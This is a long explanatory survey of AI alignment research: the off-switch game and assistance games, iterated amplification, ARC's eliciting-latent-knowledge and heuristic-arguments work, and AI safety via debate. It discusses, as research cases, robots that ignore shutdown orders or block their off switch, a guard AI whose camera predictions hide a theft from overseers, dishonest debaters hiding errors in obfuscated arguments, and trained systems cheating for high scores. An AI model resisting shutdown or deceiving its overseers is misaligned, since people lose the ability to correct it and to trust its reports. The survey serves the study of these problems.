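With these payoffs and a 30% error rate, the robot stops deferring once its confidence passes about 82%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), the same curve that links scores to choices in RLHF. A larger β means a more erratic human. With β at 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12%. For a robot that is 90% confident, deferring is worth 6.3, so it overrides her. With β at 5, deferring is worth 7.9, so it defers.

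Sometimes the robot should override the human. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The last row of the table shows that uncertainty isn't always enough. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then have little idea which action to propose.

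### When the machine's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot's beliefs about what the human might want are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which they aren't. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it calculates the value as 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells this robot about θ can change its choice. The robot treats an order to shut down only as evidence about θ, so it ignores the order.

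In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These cases lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, her average payoff can be positive again, at 0.9. But a faulty robot may then avoid any situation in which she can give the order. Carey, whose research MIRI funded, argues that engineers are unlikely to get all of a machine's beliefs right, so shutdown mechanisms should depend on one small module that they can verify.

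### Fully updated deference

MIRI's best-known objection to the scheme concerns an option the off-switch game leaves out. The robot could block the switch, learn what the human wants by watching her, and then decide. Suppose watching doesn't reduce the payoff and reveals whether U is +10 or −20. If the robot is 60% confident that U is +10, this plan has an expected value of 6, compared with 1.8 for deferring to the human who errs 30% of the time. At 90% confidence, the values are 9 and 5.7. *Fully updated deference* argues that once the robot has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed the omission of other sources of information as an important limitation of their model.

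In this calculation the human gains too, because the robot ends up doing what she wants. The objection matters if the robot's final conclusion is wrong. MIRI argues that any prior that people currently know how to write would probably lead the robot to a goal far from what they want, and that the robot would resist attempts to correct the prior.

In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A machine that started from a broad prior would ask permission and act cautiously while it still had something to learn. If its watching is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with letting it continue. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway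 line, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has the usual reason to defer. Russell added that even if the prior excluded people's true preferences, a machine that maximised something 0.1% different would still give them at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which would probably be far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't have to be certain before it acts. It stops looking for evidence when it expects that more won't be worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that average, under any rule people can now state, to be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He granted Russell that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but argued that if the rule is wrong, the machine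 won't let anyone fix it.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine can go wrong in a way that further evidence won't correct. Russell's 99.9% assumes that the machine would settle on a goal very close to the right one, which isn't guaranteed when it learns from behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for a very wide class of models of human behaviour, even an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour or in the model of the environment can remove any guarantee of a reliable inference. The theorems don't show that small errors usually lead to disaster. Yudkowsky's much stronger claim about every rule anyone can state rests on his confidence that he could show what was wrong with each one, and he gave no proof.

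### AssistanceZero

A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to build an assistance game into a large neural network. Larsen and Lifland both expected in 2022 that such networks would lead to AGI. Larsen thought the hard part was getting a network to try to satisfy a person at all, which CIRL assumes it will do. Russell replied in the 2022 exchange that not every powerful system is purely a trained network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a network with an explicit search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted the example for games with precise rules, as long as the program later faces situations like those in its training. That condition can fail even in Go. CHAI's *Progress Report* describes how its researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a silly strategy that no human would fall for.

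Assistance games were very hard to solve at a realistic size. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows their own goal, θ, to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Even so, most games in the literature had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

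Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose 1 for each mistake. Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did badly. Most of their guesses early in training were wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing. The best one contributed 7% of the house.

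AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules of the game and a way to determine who has won. An assistant isn't given the goal or the human's next action, so Laidlaw and colleagues designed a network with four outputs. As in AlphaZero, one suggests actions and another estimates how well the game will go. The third predicts the human's next action, and the fourth predicts the goal by assigning a probability to each type of block at each position. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's block moves from 200 to 158.

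An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated human may learn to help someone who behaves like no real person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Simulated builders that only maximised reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Builders that only copied the recordings were too slow, and even the better versions finished only 17% or 18%. A builder that combined copying with planning finished 44%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their main comparison.

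| Assistant | Simulated human's block moves | Share built by assistant | Real people's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others itself.

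This is good evidence that assistance games can handle a huge number of goals, but it doesn't test the argument about safety. The game has no off switch. Its designers also knew the exact form of the reward, so the assistant could always represent the true goal, whereas Carey and MIRI worry about machines that can't. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't make a full comparison with RLHF. They thought people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, so they used only imitation, the first stage of the usual RLHF process.

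They also sketch a version for language models. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. Tests that the user never sees could give a coding assistant an incentive to fix bugs the user would miss. For the 2,000-page trial file, the equivalent would be to score a report on whether the drug is safe. Someone would need to know the answer for enough training cases, and the doctor couldn't check it.

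In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two players repeat many times. Over T rounds, the pair's total reward falls short of about 63% of the best possible total by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round halves each time T grows sixteenfold. They also prove that guaranteeing a fraction better than 63% is computationally intractable. Their guarantee requires the human as well as the assistant to follow a prescribed algorithm, which limits how well it applies to ordinary users.

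In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, without inferring a reward. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The method learns from existing text and needs no explicit human feedback, but it lacks the explicit uncertainty about goals that the off-switch argument depends on.

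### From Berkeley to Google DeepMind

CHAI opened in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell, its founder, explained his agenda to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The centre's research has always been broader than that agenda. In 2022, Larsen and Lifland estimated that it had about 20 full-time researchers, many working on independent approaches. One such project measured how far a neural network divides into separate modules.

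The school spread as its students and co-authors took other posts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on both 2016 papers, became an assistant professor at MIT (CHAI, 2021) and set up a lab there to work on specifying rewards and on social norms. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at Berkeley, was first author on a 2020 paper showing that finding the best assistant for a human whose policy is fixed is equivalent to a single-agent planning problem.

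Shah and Anca Dragan, a co-author of both 2016 papers, went on to lead alignment work at Google DeepMind, where the methods are mostly different. Shah is the first author of the company's public alignment agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Arb Research lists both researchers under work that adjusts language models after their initial training. The difference in methods fits Larsen and Lifland's objection, since a company that trains large networks needs methods that work on them. Dragan has also continued to work in the older school, and both AssistanceZero and the empowerment study list her as a Berkeley author.

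## Iterated amplification and the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification at OpenAI in the late 2010s. A person and several copies of an AI system answer a question together, a new system learns to give the same answer alone, and the process repeats with the new system as the helper. Unlike an assistance game, this doesn't require the machine to have a sound model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The plan left open the hard problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Solving it became the first project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Christiano founded in 2021.

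### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the human H and the current model X. Each round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and can ask more.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
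4. Training adjusts X to produce that answer directly.
5. The improved X becomes the helper for the next round.

The first three steps are amplification and the fourth is distillation, so the loop is X_{n+1} = Distil(Amplify^H(X_n)). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this version imitative amplification because X learns by copying the amplified team. X could also learn by reinforcement, with the team supplying the reward.

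At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and X learns only what H can answer unaided. H can then leave those questions to X and tackle slightly harder ones. AlphaZero also learns from a stronger version of itself, by imitating the results of its own search, but the rules of Go determine who won. Amplification has no such external score, so the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses to combine X's answers to the smaller questions.

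With the 2,000-page trial file, the doctor can ask whether patients on the drug fell ill more often than those on the placebo, whether any organ shows a pattern of damage, and why some patients dropped out. Her helpers have learned from earlier rounds in which someone split similar questions into smaller ones. If every question splits into three and each part covers a third of the pages, seven levels bring each part below one page, because 3^7 is 2,187. Ten levels would produce 3^10, or 59,049, questions at the bottom. Nobody has to ask all of them, because each round carries out only one level of splitting and the model has already learned the rest.

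The same growth multiplies mistakes. Suppose distillation makes 1% of answers wrong, and the doctor's answer is right only if all three sub-answers are. A model that is 99% accurate then produces a successor that is right 0.99 × 0.99³ of the time, or 96%. Accuracy falls to 88% and then 67% over the next two rounds.

The doctor can prevent this if she is good at spotting wrong sub-answers. Accuracy settles at about 98.6% if she catches and fixes nine in ten, but eventually falls to about 23% if she catches only half. These figures are for independent mistakes, whereas copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

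### Tests on puzzles, people and novels

Christiano and his co-authors tried the loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the task is to find where an item ends up after several shuffles. To follow an item through 12 shuffles, H asks where it is after 6, and then where an item in that position goes after 6 more. Others involved finding the shortest path through a network or the value of a variable.

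H was a hand-written algorithm. The researchers consulted it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle during training, and a second network learned to imitate it and took its place the rest of the time. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. A model trained by amplification learned the puzzles almost as quickly, using about twice the computation per question, without ever seeing a correct answer to a whole problem. Errors built up only slightly from one level to the next. Some of the hand-written splits included checks, such as testing whether a proposed next step on a path was next to the last one.

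As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments can't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. Ought, a nonprofit founded in about 2018, studied that question by having people each work briefly on a small piece of a problem without seeing the whole. The trials didn't settle it. A year after Ought's 2020 report, OpenAI researchers cited it when they wrote that how far natural tasks can be split up is an open question. By 2022, according to Larsen and Lifland, Ought was working on supervising how a model reaches an answer instead of the answer itself, and on tools to help alignment researchers.

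In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Jan Leike and Christiano managed the team. A simple program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. At each level, contractors wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, much as in RLHF. They could do this without reading the books. Reading them would have made each comparison more than 50 times as expensive.

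About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones. Many of the others left out important details or missed the broader context. In one version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, a woman named Laura with advanced breast cancer appears with no explanation of who she is.

Wu and colleagues note that a reader can trace a suspicious statement down through the lower summaries to the original page. An omission is much harder to trace. If the model leaves the liver injuries out of its summary of the appendix, no later summary will contain them, and a doctor comparing those summaries will see no sign that anything is missing. In Christiano's full scheme she could ask about the liver directly, but she would have to think of the question herself.

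Factored cognition, the school's term for splitting thought into small pieces, reappeared in 2024 when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asks whether this was "the revenge of factored cognition". The resemblance is only partial, because companies train such models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, while Christiano designed amplification for problems whose answers nobody can check.

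### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to amplification in 2018, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky thought that the plan would work only if it met several conditions at once, and that whatever made one easier to meet made another harder.

First, iterated amplification requires small pieces of thinking to add up to great ability. Yudkowsky considered a version in which each simulated person works for only one day. He imagined people who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and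 Yudkowsky disagreed and running the experiment.

If such a team succeeded, its members might be like clerks who carry out a calculation that none of them understands. Yudkowsky borrowed this image from the philosopher John Searle, who described a man answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Even kind clerks can't guide the result if none of them can tell what the calculation is for. The plan therefore needs another assumption, and Yudkowsky didn't know which one Christiano had in mind. In his comments, Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought a system goes wrong because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat.

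Yudkowsky liked one part of the plan, the use of imitation. Most training rewards whatever is easy to test, and a system can pass the test while also doing something else. For example, an AI could write a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also uses the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person wouldn't do this. But Yudkowsky argued that perfect imitation takes more ability than the original has. People need pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator, even though they are much smarter than one. Developers would need an extremely powerful AI before they could start, and would have no reason to trust it. If they settled for an imitation good enough to fool human judges, the AI could again do unwanted things that the judges didn't notice.

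Christiano also planned for imperfect imitation. He wanted the amplified team, which is smarter than the model it is training, to inspect that model's reasoning for hidden side effects, which he called informed oversight. He also wanted separate methods for preventing rare disasters. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Speed was another problem. One early idea was to train a million different predictors of human behaviour and discard those that failed when tested against real people. Christiano agreed that running a million times slower than competitors was unacceptable, and thought that even ten times slower would almost certainly be fatal. He had lost confidence in the idea.

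Christiano agreed that most of these difficulties were real, but he thought rival approaches faced them too. He described work on decision theory and logical uncertainty as "procrastinating on the key difficulties". Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. The puzzles and book summaries are relevant mainly to the first objection. They offer Christiano limited support, because the puzzles had known solutions and most of the summaries were mediocre. Neither tested whether an overseer could detect a hidden purpose.

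### The diamond in the vault

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote ARC's first report. It treats a central difficulty of informed oversight as a separate problem, which they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers possible actions and predicts what the security camera would show after each one. Suppose it considers a plan that would let a thief take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The system correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond. To make that prediction it has to represent the picture, so its internal activity probably contains the information that the diamond is gone, but people looking at the predicted footage would think the diamond was still there.

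ARC wants to train a reporter, a second component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for cases they understand, but on those cases a reporter that translates the information in that activity would do just as well as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
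|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training on the first two rows can't distinguish them, and may favour the wrong one because, as Larsen and Lifland explain, a person can be simpler to model than the AI's own knowledge. Adding training examples with pictures helps against that trick, but a more capable system might know of others that no person could recognise and label. The medical equivalent is a model that has linked the liver injuries to the drug but tells the doctor what she would conclude from its report.

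The Alignment Research Center did this work mostly on paper. Someone proposed a training method, and the researchers looked for a plausible story in which it eventually failed. If they found one, they rejected the method without building it. This let them consider many ideas quickly, but they admitted that they might reject methods that would work in practice thanks to some helpful structure in real neural networks.

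*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) found that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. Larsen wasn't sure that a solution exists even in theory. He also worried that training a model to satisfy its reporter would push it towards whatever the reporter gets wrong. He still considered ELK one of the most promising approaches in the field. ELK remains unsolved, and in 2026 Anthropic used it as an example of a task that people find hard to supervise.

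### Heuristic arguments

The two reporters give the same answers in training for different reasons. Similarly, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, but in the last row it shows one because of the picture. If researchers had a precise explanation of why the system usually predicts a diamond on screen, they could check whether that explanation still held in a new case. They could then notice that something had changed without understanding the thief's trick. ARC therefore began to look for a mathematical definition of an explanation.

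Nobody can prove much about the average behaviour of a large network, so in 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments as a less demanding alternative to proof. Researchers using this method start by assuming that quantities are independent and revise their estimate whenever they find a reason to think otherwise.

Prime numbers show how this works. About 7.2% of numbers near a million are prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%. Similar corrections for larger primes bring it to about 0.69%, close to the actual frequency, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

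The approach could help AI safety by estimating the chance of events too rare to find by testing. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's progress report of November 2025, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Finding an example by random testing would take about 10^18 trials. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each from a few million trials and multiply the three estimates.

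ARC's agenda now centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that whatever researchers can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well, with the same amount of computation, by analysing how the network works, though they may need to know how it was trained. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits the principle with turning a philosophical programme into a series of concrete technical problems.

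In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes discouraging first tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that analysed the models' internals did better than plain random sampling but worse than cleverer ways of choosing which inputs to try. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

It had more success there. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. A single neuron shows why this can be efficient. Suppose the neuron outputs positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, and its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Calculus gives an average output of about 0.399, while random sampling would need about 340,000 trials to reduce the typical error to 0.001.

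In a network with several layers, the neurons influence one another and their values no longer follow a bell curve. The algorithm passes a short description of these values from layer to layer. The description contains each neuron's average value and, in versions that use more compute, the relationships among pairs, triples or groups of four neurons. In a wide network with random weights, the relationships between neurons are mostly weak, so a short description leaves out little.

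With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling. With four hidden layers the advantage was 10 to 100 times, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare events, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30% on a budget equivalent to about 5,700 random samples, at which random sampling does worse than guessing zero.

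These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current code is less impressive when measured by running time. A bigger limitation is that a random network has learned nothing. Training creates the behaviour that matters for safety, along with structure that the algorithm isn't designed to handle. When ARC used its estimates to train a small network to copy another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC says it can't yet fully explain even very small trained networks. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

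David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts on obstacles to the agenda. He asks whether any scoring rule could make all the right trade-offs between explanations, so that a computer could search for good explanations. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that people could have raised similar doubts about neural networks. A network can't memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall, and someone might have asked what would lead it to look for a general rule, yet training finds such rules. The comparison makes the search for explanations seem less hopeless, but training has a clear measure of success, prediction error, and ARC is still looking for an equivalent.

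### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then started ARC. A project at ARC led by Beth Barnes tested whether language models could gain power. It evaluated GPT-4 and Claude before becoming the independent organisation METR. In 2024 Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he still advises. He returned to ARC as executive director in summer 2026, with Hilton as vice-president of research. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee.

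Christiano explains his decision in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He also thinks developers might badly apply methods that could work in principle, but he regards ARC's work as a backup plan for the case where the methods themselves fail.

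The plan depends on two claims. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists tend to find explanations for surprising results when they study them for long enough. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than an even chance. If both are true, researchers could predict when a model would stop giving truthful answers, for example because it no longer believed it was in training. ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations. An explanation of a chess program would be a huge mathematical object that a computer could use to calculate how likely the program is to win.

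He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. If the project is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. These are personal judgements, and the results on random networks provide little evidence for them.

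In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within the next 6 to 12 months. If developers built AI as fast and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about one in two. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes for much better odds, and he stressed that no quantitative model supports these numbers. He worries that training produces systems that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the industry should probably slow down now. He was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation.

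Paul Christiano still spends most of his time on theory, but he no longer thinks most of the field should. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment overemphasized inventing new methods, and that most alignment work should aim at a scientific understanding of how models behave.

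## Debate between AI systems

With amplification, the doctor reviewing the trial file has to think of the right questions herself. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which is rewarded for exposing flaws in the first system's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), after coming across it while trying to understand amplification better.

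### The rules of the game

Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

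The debaters choose their own answers, and both may give the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that each will learn to tell the truth because the truth is easier to defend. This depends on what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

One debater, Alice, might answer that the drug is safe. The other, Bob, might say it isn't, because an appendix records liver injuries in nine patients who took it. Alice replies that all nine had liver disease before the trial began. Bob picks one of them and says that her blood tests at enrolment, on page 1,312, were normal. The doctor turns to that page, sees that Bob is right, and awards him the debate.

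The judge has read one page and hasn't looked at the other eight patients or considered any argument that Alice left out. But if Alice had a better defence, for example that just as many patients on the placebo had liver injuries, she would have used it. One line of argument between strong debaters is therefore evidence about all the lines they didn't follow. Similarly, an amateur can watch a single game of Go between two professionals, count the score, and get a fair idea of which is the better player.

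Bob needs to find only one flaw, so he would win this exchange even if the other eight patients did have earlier liver disease. That rule gives Alice a reason to claim no more than she can defend. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the real page, because the debate would be useless if Alice could forge page 1,312.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues studied how powerful the game is by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, they can answer the questions in NP, such as whether a large puzzle can be solved. Each further exchange may add power. If the number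 of exchanges can also grow polynomially, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. The judge can't count them, but the rules make Alice say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 41,538 for the lower half, she has to give 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge checks some additions and tests whether that number is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

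Bob can do this only if he knows which half contains the error, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge follows the rules without mistakes. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters, and Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only".

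They also worried that people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. Two debaters that had become honest might also forget how to expose a lie, and then one of them could start lying again and win.

### Debating over six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real debate, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six pixels, picked at random from the inked parts. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge.

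| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for honesty only if the honest debater beat all nine. Making the liar commit to a digit helps the honest debater choose which pixels to reveal. If the liar claims an 8, the honest debater can reveal the pixels that best distinguish the true digit from an 8. Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected this was because the debaters could show ink but not blank paper, so they couldn't prove that a stroke was missing.

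These debaters chose each move by searching through 10,000 possible continuations, with full access to the judge, and were not trained. The results therefore show roughly what very strong play can achieve, not whether training would find it. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas most statements in a real debate could be false.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

OpenAI next tried debates between people. Beth Barnes, then at the company, ran them with Christiano, using physics questions among others, and discussed her debate research in an interview with AXRP (2021). Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. One remedy was cross-examination. In the version for AI systems, the judge's side saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opposing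 debater can later question that copy, which has no information about the debate since then. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the theoretical result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class at least as large.

They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which have many plausible steps and a few errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither can find the errors.

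Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but reliably identifying a false one in every round would amount to finding a factor.

A judge might learn to distrust that particular trick. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. Something similar could happen with the trial file. From thousands of earlier drugs, both models might have learned to recognise drugs that damage the liver, without being able to explain how. Alice could then defend the drug with 1,000 small claims about doses, medical histories and statistics, one of them false. If Bob challenges a claim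 at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing her. He can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say that about a sound argument of the same length, and in both cases almost every claim the doctor checks will be true.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind. Amplification has the same weakness. The PSPACE result had suggested that debaters could vouch for an enormous argument by examining only a tiny part of it, but with limited computing power they can essentially vouch only for what they could have checked in full.

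### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a form of debate in which one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, instead of splitting the question. The other debater points to one step they think is wrong, and the judge examines only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. An honest debater has to do little more work than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

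People disagree, so the rules also have to handle uncertain judgements. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This version also assumes a limit on how errors build up. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer should shift by at most K points, where K is small. The number of judgements required grows as K² and can be large even when K is small. Taken literally, the published formula calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step when K is 1. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements grows, but not for estimating how many would be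 needed in practice.

A greater difficulty is that Alice must produce the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer through short reasoning that only another AI can judge, while the version a person could check is too long to write. A model that recognises dangerous drugs by experience would have to turn that experience into steps the doctor could follow.

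### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice split her argument again but no longer expect Bob to find the flaw. He only has to be reasonable about his uncertainty:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be right.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination is.
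4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. Suppose she offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. Alice picks one and says 75% is too low. If a person judged that subclaim immediately, she would gain 0.25 points if it was true and lose 0.75 if it was false. Her average score is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

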